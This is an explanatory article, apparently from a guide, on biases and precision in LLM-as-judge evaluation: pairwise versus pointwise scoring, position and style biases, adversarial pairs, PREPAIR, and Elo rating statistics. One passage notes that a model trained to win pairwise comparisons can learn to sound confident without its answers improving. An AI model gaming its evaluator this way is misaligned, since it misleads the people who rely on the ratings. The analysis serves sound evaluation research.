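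On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The instability was concentrated in a few tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. On one reasoning task, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one. The share could exceed half because the judge could also declare a tie.

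These figures mix chance with position bias, because the order of the answers changed between repeats. A judge that always picked the first answer would seem to reverse its verdict half the time. The study reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, which won most of the verdicts on 21 of the 29 tasks. However, the study uses the label A both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the judge may have been favouring its own answers.

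Part of the instability arises because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. With temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking a majority vote over several repeats also helps, but it converges on the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. The majority verdict also changed in 5 of 20 cases when Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning.

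The judges' own scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can produce a winner even when the preference is weak or nonexistent.

Another possible explanation is that direct comparison picked up slight differences that the judges' scores could barely show. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scale left little room to separate one good answer from another. The gaps were also larger than chance alone would produce. A judge's repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the averages of 50 scores for two equally good answers would typically differ by about 0.1. The judges therefore probably did see a slight difference in some of the pairs. The study had no human verdicts on these pairs, so it can't show whether the winning answers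 were better.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

To test whether judges pick winners for bad reasons, researchers need pairs of answers with a known correct verdict. Tripathi and colleagues built 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting instructions a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three instructions, then rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any of them. Four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families judged the pairs, with instructions to consider only the formatting.

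Since both answers followed every instruction, the correct verdict was a tie. In pairwise comparison, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties and told them to ignore length. When they scored the answers separately, 85% to 93% of the pairs received equal scores. The researchers had combined the pairwise results from both orders of the answers, so a simple preference for one position doesn't explain the difference.

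Equal scores were correct here, but pointwise judges also give equal scores to answers that differ, as GPT-5 did in the experiment on tied scores described earlier. The researchers therefore made some answers worse by breaking one, two or three of the formatting instructions. Both methods usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive barely changed pointwise accuracy but sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the program had established which answer was better.

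The study's best-known figures come from a different experiment, on MT-Bench. The judges first chose between two existing answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions not to change its facts or mistakes. When the judges evaluated the pair again, the rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases with pairwise comparison and 9% with pointwise scores. The results were similar for all four judges and all three styles.

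The experiment shows that pairwise verdicts were much more sensitive to the rewriting, but these percentages are not error rates. MT-Bench answers are open-ended, so no program could check whether the new verdict was wrong, and o3-mini may have improved some answers in ways that deserved credit.

That sensitivity can affect a leaderboard. The researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the rankings. The models rose considerably in the ranking based on pairwise verdicts but shifted less in the one based on pointwise scores. Both rankings used Elo ratings, which the researchers calculated for the pointwise scores by first converting them into pairwise verdicts, so the difference came from how they had asked the judges.

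### Adversarial and ordinary answers

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar weakness using 319 adversarial pairs from a test set called LLMBar. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. In 226 pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. GPT-4 wrote deliberately unhelpful answers for another 47, and people constructed the remaining 46.

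*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of judging methods, gives an example of an answer that looks better than it is. The task is to find the most common word in a sentence. One answer just lists "from", "a" and "perspective", which is correct because each appears twice. The other is a complete, confident sentence naming "humans", which appears only once.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the judges on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of their verdicts that agreed with the human verdicts.

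| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Pointwise scoring did better than pairwise comparison on adversarial pairs but worse on ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 36% of the adversarial pairs right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which means that the polished answers misled it. The gap between the methods was only 2 points for GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the table.

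The pairwise advantage on ordinary answers may come partly from how the pointwise scores were calculated. For the adversarial pairs, the researchers calculated finer scores from the judge's probabilities. For MT-Bench, they used the score the judge gave, which is coarse and can produce ties. A tie counts as an error whenever people preferred one of the answers.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that a side-by-side comparison draws the judge's attention to features that are easy to compare, such as fluency or tone. They compare this to a job interview in which the more fluent speaker beats the candidate with stronger technical skills. A judge that sees only one answer can focus more easily on whether it does what the prompt asked.

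To look for evidence of this, they asked judges to explain their verdicts, then read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 cases, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chosen it anyway. The judge's mistake in those cases was in weighing the flaw, which fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

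A simpler mechanism could also contribute. If a confident tone makes an answer seem slightly better, it may add a tenth of a point to the answer's score, which rounding can remove. In a pairwise comparison of two otherwise equal answers, the same preference can decide the verdict. The judge would then have the same bias under both methods, but pairwise comparison would make it more visible. Pairwise comparison also magnifies small differences in quality, which explains why it can be more accurate on ordinary answers.

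Adversarial pairs show how a judge chooses when the better-looking answer is worse, but not how often that situation arises. In *REIFE*, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly on 82.5% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 36.4% of the adversarial ones. Judges' rankings on MT-Bench matched their rankings on the ordinary pairs (rank correlation 0.94) more closely than their rankings on the adversarial pairs (0.63).

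Newer judges may also be less easily distracted, at least by length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdicts of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. They warn that this may not hold with other instructions or tasks. Neither distractor study tested a judge released after 2024, so the 35% figure may not apply to current models.

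Adversarial results matter more when developers have a reason to exploit the judge. A model trained to win pairwise comparisons can learn to sound confident whether or not its answers improve. Its ordinary answers would then start to resemble the adversarial ones.

### Analysing each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues propose PREPAIR, which combines pointwise and pairwise evaluation. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both answers and both analyses, and chooses a winner. Analysing an answer takes one extra call to the judge, but the organiser can reuse the analysis in every comparison that includes that answer.

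The paper reports an average relative improvement of 24.48% on the adversarial pairs across six judges. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, from 60% to 71%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 18 points, while GPT-4o gained only 0.3. On ordinary pairs, two of the four judges tested did about 3 points worse with PREPAIR, and the other two hardly changed.

Having the judge analyze each answer without seeing the other seems to matter. In a control version, where the judge wrote analyses in the same format but could see both answers, accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose by only about 3 points. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, without separate analyses, slightly lowered the average.

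*REIFE* independently tested 15 judging methods, including PREPAIR, with 25 open-weight models on four datasets. PREPAIR had the highest average accuracy, at 67.9%, compared with 66.2% for plain pairwise comparison. Most of the gain came from the adversarial pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. On a dataset of summaries written to detailed instructions, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%.

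PREPAIR helped weaker judges most. When each method used its best model for each dataset, PREPAIR ranked seventh, with an average accuracy of 85.8%, one point above plain comparison. Having the judge write its own reference answer before comparing the two candidates did better, at 86.9%.

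## When comparing gives more precision than scoring

A score seems to carry more information than a choice, because two scores show how much better one answer is, while a choice shows only which is better. An organiser can turn scores into choices, but not the reverse. A score on a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two answers.

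A ranking based on people's choices between two answers can beat the best ranking based on their scores only if people don't choose by scoring both answers and picking the higher score. If they did choose that way, their choices would be a calculation on their scores, and no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever the data measure. This result from information theory is called the data processing inequality.

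*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) argued that people don't choose between two items by scoring each and picking the higher score. If comparing is a different mental process from scoring, a direct choice can contain less random error than a choice derived from two scores. If the error is reduced enough, direct choices could produce the more precise ranking, even though each gives only one bit of information.

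### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

The researchers tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and assigned each worker at random to a scoring version or a comparing version. In five tasks, the scoring version asked for a number with a true value:

- the share of a box that a circle fills
- a person's age in a photograph
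- the distance between two American cities
- the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph
- the frequency of a piano note

The other two asked for opinions on advertising taglines and image search results. The comparison version showed the same items two at a time and asked, for example, which circle was bigger or which person was older.

To compare the two versions, the researchers turned each worker's scores into choices by pairing the answers to consecutive questions. For tasks with a true value, they measured the share of wrong choices, counting a tie between two scores as half an error. For the two opinion tasks, they measured how often workers' choices differed.

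| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

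These figures come from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which revised several of the 2014 results. The biggest revision was to city distances, for which the 2014 paper reported 46% errors and a time of 305 seconds with scoring. Those numbers made comparing look far better than it does in the corrected table.

Comparing still produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, while scoring did slightly better for taglines. The gap was widest for circles and piano notes, where workers can see or hear the difference between two items but have to turn an impression into an unfamiliar number to score one.

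Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalysed six of the tasks, leaving out the circles. They tested whether the direct choices and the choices derived from scores could have come from the same underlying probabilities. They rejected this for the six tasks together (p = 0.003), which supports the claim that people don't compare by scoring first. Among the individual tasks, only the ages showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). The p-value for city distances was 0.75, so those data are quite compatible with no difference. The test detects differences in any direction, so even a clear result doesn't establish that comparing is more accurate.

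### Judging time per answer

Workers finished the comparing version sooner in every task, but they also had half as many questions to answer. Ten photographs require ten age estimates but form only five pairs. For the 16 city distances, Rastogi and colleagues list 408 direct choices and 392 derived from scores, which fits 51 workers making eight comparisons each and 49 workers giving 16 scores each. The counts for the other five tasks fit the same pattern.

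Dividing the median times by the number of answers removes most of the advantage.

| Task | Comparisons per worker | Scores per worker | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| City distances | 8 | 16 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Spelling mistakes | 4 | 8 | 79 | 66 |
| Piano notes | 5 | 10 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Taglines | 5 | 10 | 50 | 34 |
| Search results | 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

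A comparison took between 11% less time and 47% more time than a score. These figures slightly overstate the time a comparison took, because they include time spent reading the instructions, which was spread over fewer answers when workers compared items. Each comparison covered two items, so comparing was faster per item, though not per judgement.

Comparing was slowest relative to scoring in the two tasks that involved the most reading, taglines and spelling mistakes. Chatbot answers can run to hundreds of words. If reading takes most of the judge's time, comparing two such answers could take nearly twice as long as scoring one.

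The researchers also tested how well five workers could recover the true values. They repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated the values from their raw scores or their choices. This was possible for only three tasks. Of the others, two had no true values, the circle task had shown each worker different circles, and the photograph task had used separate pairs with no comparisons linking them.

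Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. The five comparers did better than the five scorers on all three tasks, although they gave half as many answers. Tau was 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling mistakes, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.55 against 0.09 for city distances. Comparing also had lower squared error on distances and piano notes, while the two methods had nearly the same error on spelling mistakes.

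The result for city distances may be unreliable. A worker who puts 20% of pairs in the wrong order should have a tau of about 0.6, yet five such workers together scored 0.09. A few wild guesses may have distorted the averages. Or the result may still reflect the data behind the 2014 error rate of 46%, which would give a tau of about 0.08. The 2015 paper revised the error rates but repeated the 2014 results for groups of five unchanged.

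### What the theorem establishes

Pairwise comparison can have a lower error per judgement and still give a less precise ranking, because each choice carries only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues therefore derived how the error of the final estimates depends on the number of items and judgements.

They assume that every item has a true quality. A score equals that quality plus Gaussian noise (random error that follows the bell curve) with variance σ². In a comparison, the judge perceives the difference between two qualities plus Gaussian noise with variance τ², and reports only which item seemed better. Suppose there are M items and N judgements, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. For a large enough N, Shah and colleagues prove that the average squared error per item is

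scoring: σ² × M/N

comparing: between 0.0008κ × τ² × M/N and (5/κ²) × τ² × M/N

These are minimax errors, the worst-case errors of the best possible estimation method. κ depends on how widely the items' qualities vary compared with τ. It is at most 1/4, and it approaches 1/4 when the items are nearly equal in quality.

Both errors are proportional to M/N, so if the number of items doubles, both methods need twice as many judgements to stay equally precise. The extra detail in scores doesn't matter more when there are more items or judgements. The choice between the methods depends on how noisy each judgement is and how widely the items vary in quality.

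The theorem doesn't establish how much less noisy a comparison has to be than a score. Even with κ at 1/4, the constants for comparing run from 0.0002 to 80, a factor of 400,000. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage for comparing only if the standard deviation of a comparison's noise is less than a ninth of a score's, and for scoring only if it is more than 70 times a score's. Any realistic judge falls in between. The range is wider when the items vary more, and Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

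### Nearly equal models

An exact boundary is available in a simpler case, which also resembles the top of a leaderboard. Suppose the M models are nearly equal, the noise is Gaussian, and the organiser can afford N judgements of either kind. With scores, each model receives N/M of them, so its average has a variance of σ²M/N. The estimated gap between two models then has a variance of

2σ² × M/N

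Let g be the small true gap between models A and B. In a comparison, the chance that A wins is about ½ + g/(τ√(2π)). Each verdict counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of about ¼. To convert a share of wins into a gap, the organiser multiplies by τ√(2π), which makes the variance per verdict 2πτ² × ¼, or about 1.57τ². If the judge reported the size of the perceived difference instead, the variance would be τ². Reducing the judgement to one bit therefore loses as much precision as discarding about 36% of the comparisons. This is far less than the drop from 6.7 bits to one bit suggests, because most of the extra digits in a noisy score are noise.

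If the organiser spreads N comparisons evenly over all pairs and fits the strengths together, the estimated gap between two models has a variance of

(π/2)τ² × (M − 1)/N

Comparing is more precise when this is smaller than the variance from scoring:

τ² < (4/π)σ² × M/(M − 1)

The third column below applies when a comparison costs twice as much as a score, so the organiser can afford only half as many comparisons.

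| Number of models | Comparing wins if τ² is below | The same, if a comparison costs double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.55σ² | 1.27σ² |
| 3 | 1.91σ² | 0.95σ² |
| 10 | 1.41σ² | 0.71σ² |
| 100 | 1.29σ² | 0.64σ² |

The threshold is highest for two models because the gap between them is the only one that matters, and a comparison measures it. With more models, it also helps to know whether A and B are both better than the rest, which you could learn from their two scores but not from a verdict between them.

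Suppose a judge compares two answers by scoring each independently and subtracting. The noise variances of the two scores add, so τ² = 2σ². N comparisons then give more precision than N scores for two models, but less for three or more. The result for two models doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because each comparison contains two scores, so N comparisons involve twice as much judging as N scores. If each comparison counts as two judgments, scoring is more precise for this judge with any number of models.

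In the earlier example, two models answered the same 400 prompts, and scoring all 800 answers gave a gap with a standard error of about 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. If the judge instead compares the two answers to each prompt by subtracting scores, the standard error is about 25% larger. For comparing to be as precise as scoring with the same amount of reading, τ² has to fall from 2σ² to 1.27σ². Seeing the answers together could do this, for example by helping the judge apply the same standard to both.

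The Mechanical Turk results don't guarantee so large a reduction. Shah and colleagues initially took the lower error rates to mean that a comparison is less noisy than a single score, or τ² < σ². In the later journal version, they concluded only that τ² < 2σ². This weaker conclusion is correct because the scoring error rates came from pairs of scores and so included the noise of both. It guarantees that comparing is more precise than scoring for two models at equal numbers of judgements, but not for three or more.

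The error rates allow a rough estimate of τ². If the noise was Gaussian, τ² was below 0.9σ² for circles and piano notes, and between about 1.1σ² and 1.6σ² for ages, distances and spelling mistakes, depending on how the true gaps varied. The thresholds for these numbers of items are between 1.3σ² and 1.5σ². Comparing therefore probably gave more precision per judgement on circles and piano notes, but the estimates for the other three tasks are too close to the thresholds to tell which method was more precise.

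These thresholds apply only when the models are close. When one model wins 90% of the time, the judge's choice is so predictable that a verdict gives only about half as much information about the gap as a verdict between equally good models.

The calculation also assumes that scores rise in step with quality. Bunched scores have a tiny variance but are almost useless for telling which answer is better. An organiser therefore has to measure noise relative to how much scores change with quality. Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers before choosing a method. This also exposes systematic errors such as position bias, which the calculation ignores.

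### Grading two answers side by side

Language models may not share the human habits behind the Mechanical Turk results, so researchers have tested both methods on them. The most favourable evidence for comparing comes from *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether chatbot answers read as if a native speaker had written them. It covers 47 language varieties, including regional forms of English and Spanish. Native speakers graded pairs of answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, local tone or local accuracy.

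Eight models then graded nearly 1,800 of these pairs with a detailed rubric. In one condition, the models used pointwise rating. In the other, which the researchers call pairwise, the judge saw both answers and graded each without having to choose a winner. In both conditions, the researchers worked out the winner, or a tie, from the two grades.

They measured agreement on the grades with Macro-F1. For the grade 4, for example, this combines the share of the judge's 4s that people also graded 4 with the share of people's 4s that the judge also graded 4. Macro-F1 averages the results for all five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. The table shows four of the eight judges.

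| Judge | Macro-F1, one answer at a time | Macro-F1, both answers | Correct winner or tie, one at a time | Correct winner or tie, both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 35.5 | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3 | 29.5 | 39.9% | 50.5% |
| o3 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 | 41.7% | 59.2% |

Every judge did better when it saw both answers. Macro-F1 rose by 6.3 to 12.4 points, and the share of pairs for which the judge correctly identified the winner or a tie rose by about 10 to 18 points. The best judge still got about four in ten pairs wrong.

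The judges gave grades in both conditions, so the improvement came from seeing the second answer and not from replacing grades with a choice. The second answer seems to give the judge a reference point for the scale. Showing the judge three graded examples instead also raised Macro-F1, but by less for every model, and it barely improved the choice of winner. The rubric added an average of 4.3 points of Macro-F1 to pointwise grading but only about one point to side-by-side grading.

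Grading two answers side by side gives the organiser more information than only picking the better one, since the grades also show whether both answers were poor. However, each grade may depend on which rival appeared next to the answer, so the organiser can't treat it as a fixed property of the answer.

Some of the improvement is probably due to the native speakers also having seen both answers together when they graded. Someone who would give an answer 4 on its own might give it 3 next to a better one, and only a judge that sees the same two answers can reproduce that. The results show that side-by-side grading comes closer to side-by-side human grades. They would be stronger evidence of accuracy if people had graded the answers separately.

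### Scoring and choosing on counterspeech

Alali and colleagues' study of replies to hate speech, described earlier for its uniform scores, is close to the reverse of *MENLO*. Experts scored each reply from 1 to 5, or from 1 to 3 for suitableness, and the researchers turned these scores into verdicts on pairs, counting equal scores as a tie. Twelve models judged the same pairs both by scoring each reply separately and by choosing the better one or declaring a tie.

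The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality, they found no significant overall difference between the two methods, whether the replies answered the same hateful message (p = 0.073) or different ones (p = 0.188).

That average combines large differences in both directions. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged which of two replies to the same message was more coherent, it had a kappa of 0.35 when the researchers derived the verdicts from its scores and 0.25 when it chose directly. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was 0.05 to 0.16, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern on the same task, with a kappa of 0.00 from its scores and 0.18 from direct choices. Models that gave every reply the same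 score had a kappa of zero because all their pairs became ties, while a direct choice at least required them to compare the two replies.

Agreement was low with both scores and direct choices, and it fell further when the replies answered different messages. For coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement fell to 0.08 with scores and 0.06 with direct choices.

The design may have favoured scoring. The experts used so few levels of the scale that about half of their verdicts on replies to the same message were ties. Separate scores produce ties easily, while some judges rarely declare a tie when they see two answers together. A model that correctly noticed a slight difference between two replies would have lost credit whenever the experts had given both a 2. The experts never compared two replies directly, so the study can't show which method would better match their preferences.

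The two studies differ in what the judges had to produce as well as in their results. *MENLO* asked for two grades in both conditions and checked them against the judgments of people who had seen both answers. The counterspeech study asked for a single choice in one condition and checked it against scores that people had given to replies one by one. In each study, the method closer to the human procedure had an advantage that may be unrelated to precision. The counterspeech models also had to answer without written reasoning, while the pointwise instructions in *MENLO* asked for reasoning.

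Direct choices did make the counterspeech models agree with one another. On replies to the same message, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other eleven models but only 0.11 with the experts. In the most extreme case, its choices about coherence had a kappa of 0.76 with those of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 with the experts' verdicts. Two judges with a lot of independent random error couldn't agree so closely. Their disagreement with the experts must come mostly from something they share, such as a bias or a reluctance to declare ties, or from the experts' own coarse scores. Collecting more verdicts from such judges would make the ranking more precise but no closer to the experts'.

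### Training a pointwise judge on pairs

Comparisons can also help a judge that will later score answers one at a time. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of the small model Qwen3-8B to judge answers on each of six yes-or-no criteria, including whether an answer is correct and whether it contains a hallucination (made-up information).

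Ordinary training examples for such a judge are single labelled answers. Two answers with different labels usually respond to different questions and also differ in length, style and topic, so the model can't easily learn which difference decided the label. The researchers therefore had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrite each answer to flip its label while changing as little else as possible. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two versions in both orders, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it confirmed the intended label both times. They trained Qwen3-8B both to label single answers and to choose which of two answers met the criterion. All the tests used single answers.

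| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average Macro-F1 on single answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Separate models for single answers and pairs, merged | 86.6 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone barely helped, because knowing which of two answers is better doesn't show where the pass mark lies. Adding the pairs to the single answers raised the average by 2.5 points, with gains of 1.0 to 4.7 points on individual criteria. The resulting judge also beat the best of the three larger models tested without extra training, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which averaged 78.6.

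An earlier project, Prometheus 2, had found the opposite about how to combine the two kinds of training. Its developers did better by training one model on single answers and another on pairs, then averaging the two models' parameters. Zangooei and colleagues trace the difference to where the pairs came from. Take one parameter of the model, and suppose that training on single answers alone would set it to a and training on pairs alone would set it to b. Merging the two models gives

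λa + (1 − λ)b

where λ is the weight given to the single-answer model, the same for every parameter. Training on both together gives approximately

(w·h₁·a + (1 − w)·h₂·b) / (w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂)

Here w is the share of single answers in the training data, and h₁ and h₂ measure how quickly errors on each task grow as the parameter moves away from its best value. If the pairs contain no information about a parameter, h₂ is zero and the parameter stays at a, whereas merging would still move it towards b.

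Joint training therefore works best when the pairs give information only about the criterion, which was the purpose of rewriting the answers. Pairs collected separately, as for Prometheus 2, are likely to change the model in ways unrelated to the criterion. Merging can do better in that case, because averaging the two models' parameters partly cancels their random errors.

The jointly trained judge also saw more examples than the judge trained on single answers, and a larger model wrote and checked the extra ones. Some of the 2.5-point gain may therefore come from the extra data, and the rewritten answers might have helped even as single examples.

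## Elo ratings: updating after every comparison

Online Elo turns verdicts into ratings one at a time, with a rule simple enough to work out on paper:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The expected result, E, is the win probability that the two current ratings imply on the Elo scale. The K-factor, K, sets how far one verdict can move a rating. Chess conventionally uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues note in *Elo Uncovered* (2023).

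The loser gives up as many points as the winner gains. At K = 32, a win earns 16 points against an equally rated opponent, 24 against one rated 200 points higher, and 8 against one rated 200 points lower.

### Three verdicts in two orders

Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and A wins twice before B wins once.

| Verdict | A's expected result | Change for A | A's rating | B's rating |
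|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.500 | +16.0 | 1016.0 | 984.0 |
| A wins | 0.546 | +14.5 | 1030.5 | 969.5 |
| B wins | 0.587 | −18.8 | 1011.7 | 988.3 |

A gains fewer points from its second win than from its first because it was already the favourite, and it loses more points when B wins for the same reason. Now suppose B's win comes first.

| Verdict | A's expected result | Change for A | A's rating | B's rating |
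|---|---|---|---|---|
| B wins | 0.500 | −16.0 | 984.0 | 1016.0 |
| A wins | 0.454 | +17.5 | 1001.5 | 998.5 |
| A wins | 0.504 | +15.9 | 1017.3 | 982.7 |

A has two wins and one loss in both orders, but leads by 23 points in the first and by 35 in the second. Later verdicts count for more because each update partly undoes the effect of earlier ones. The order can even change the ranking. If B wins a fourth comparison after the first sequence, the models have two wins each, but B leads by 11 points. A would lead by 11 if B's two wins had come first.

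### One noisy step uphill

The rule has a statistical meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood of a set of ratings is the probability that those ratings give to the verdicts that occurred. Ratings that fit the verdicts better have a higher likelihood, so a natural aim is to find the ratings that maximize it.

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood. If y is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, one verdict contributes

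y × ln E + (1 − y) × ln(1 − E)

With e in place of 10, the Elo-scale formula is E = 1/(1 + e^(−gap/s)), where s = 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The slope of this verdict's log-likelihood with respect to A's rating is (y − E)/s. Elo changes A's rating by K(y − E), which is K × s times that slope, so each update is a step uphill on the log-likelihood. Statisticians call this procedure stochastic gradient ascent, "stochastic" because each step follows the slope for one random verdict instead of the slope for all of them.

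*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the Elo rule is exactly a gradient step only if the expected result follows the logistic curve. Arpad Elo originally used the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the rule only approximately a gradient step.

The slopes for all the verdicts add up to A's actual wins minus its expected wins, divided by s. This total is zero for every model at the maximum-likelihood ratings. But the slope for a single verdict is never zero, because the result is 0 or 1 and the expected result lies in between. If two equally good models have exactly the right ratings and K is 32, the next verdict moves each rating 16 points away from its correct value, whichever model wins.

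With a constant K, the ratings never stop moving. In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2026) prove that the ratings approach a stable probability distribution, so the size of their fluctuations eventually stays the same. For small K, the average error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K.

### How large the fluctuations are

To estimate the size of the fluctuations for two closely matched models, let D be the error in the estimated gap between them. Each verdict raises one rating and lowers the other by about K/2, so the gap moves up or down by about K. Each jump adds about K² to the variance of D.

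The rule also pulls the gap back towards its true value. If the estimated gap is too wide by D, the expected result is too high by about D/(4s). On average, the next verdict then narrows the gap by 2K × D/(4s), which removes a fraction K/(2s) of the error and so about K/s of its variance. The fluctuations stop growing when the two effects balance:

(K/s) × variance = K², so variance = K × s

The gap therefore has a standard deviation of √(Ks), which is 75 points at K = 32, 26 at K = 4 and 13 at K = 1. On a leaderboard with many models, the errors in two ratings are nearly independent, so each rating has about half the variance of the gap, or Ks/2. Szczecinski gives this formula, building on the analysis by Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues (2022) in *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments*. In a simulation with 30 players and K = 60, the formula predicted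 a variance of 5,220 and the observed variance was about 5,807, so the formula slightly understates the variance when K is large.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce this error. For two evenly matched models, a win rate from n verdicts, converted to the Elo scale, has a variance of 4s²/n. This equals the variance of the Elo gap, Ks, when n is 4s/K. At K = 32, the Elo gap after 10,000 verdicts is therefore about as precise as a win rate from the last 22 verdicts.

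The ratings also have a small systematic error. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) shows that each model's predicted win probability is right on average in the long run, but its rating generally isn't. With two models, the average gap between their ratings is slightly too wide because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Overestimating the gap therefore raises the predicted win probability less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the average gap has to exceed the true gap for the average prediction to be right. For a true gap of 174 points and K = 32, the average gap is about 7 points too wide, which is small compared with the fluctuations in the ratings.

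### Speed against steadiness

A smaller K makes the ratings steadier but slower to reach the right level. When a new model joins a leaderboard of established models with similar strengths, each of its comparisons removes about K/(4s) of the remaining error in its rating. About 37% of the initial error remains after 4s/K comparisons, called the time constant, and about 5% after three time constants.

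| K | Standard deviation of a gap | Time constant | Comparisons to remove 95% of the initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points | 695 comparisons | 2,080 |
| 4 | 26 points | 174 comparisons | 520 |
| 16 | 53 points | 43 comparisons | 130 |
| 32 | 75 points | 22 comparisons | 65 |

Halving the fluctuations requires dividing K by four, so the new model needs four times as many comparisons to reach an accurate rating. Lopsided comparisons slow this further because they carry less information. If the new model wins 90% of its comparisons, it needs nearly three times as many as if it won half.

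Szczecinski suggests confidently calling one contestant better than another only if it leads by at least √(Ks) points. A lead of that size gives only about an 84% chance of being right. At K = 32, online Elo could not have ranked even the first and thirtieth models on Arena's November leaderboard, which were 45 points apart, with that much confidence. At K = 1 it could have, but most neighbouring models would still have been hard to separate.

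K can also change over time. LMSYS notes that the US Chess Federation bases K on how many games a player has completed, so newcomers' ratings move quickly and established players' ratings move slowly. Zanco and colleagues find that the best K falls as the number of games grows. They tested their analysis on ten seasons of Italian volleyball, the shortest of which had only 22 games per team. With a K equivalent to about 17 on the Elo scale, well within the range used in chess, the ratings hadn't converged by the end of a season. This is because the time constant at that K is about 41 games, by the table's formula. A K of about 150 worked much better. A conventional chess K can therefore be too small for a short competition and too large for a leaderboard with thousands of votes per model.

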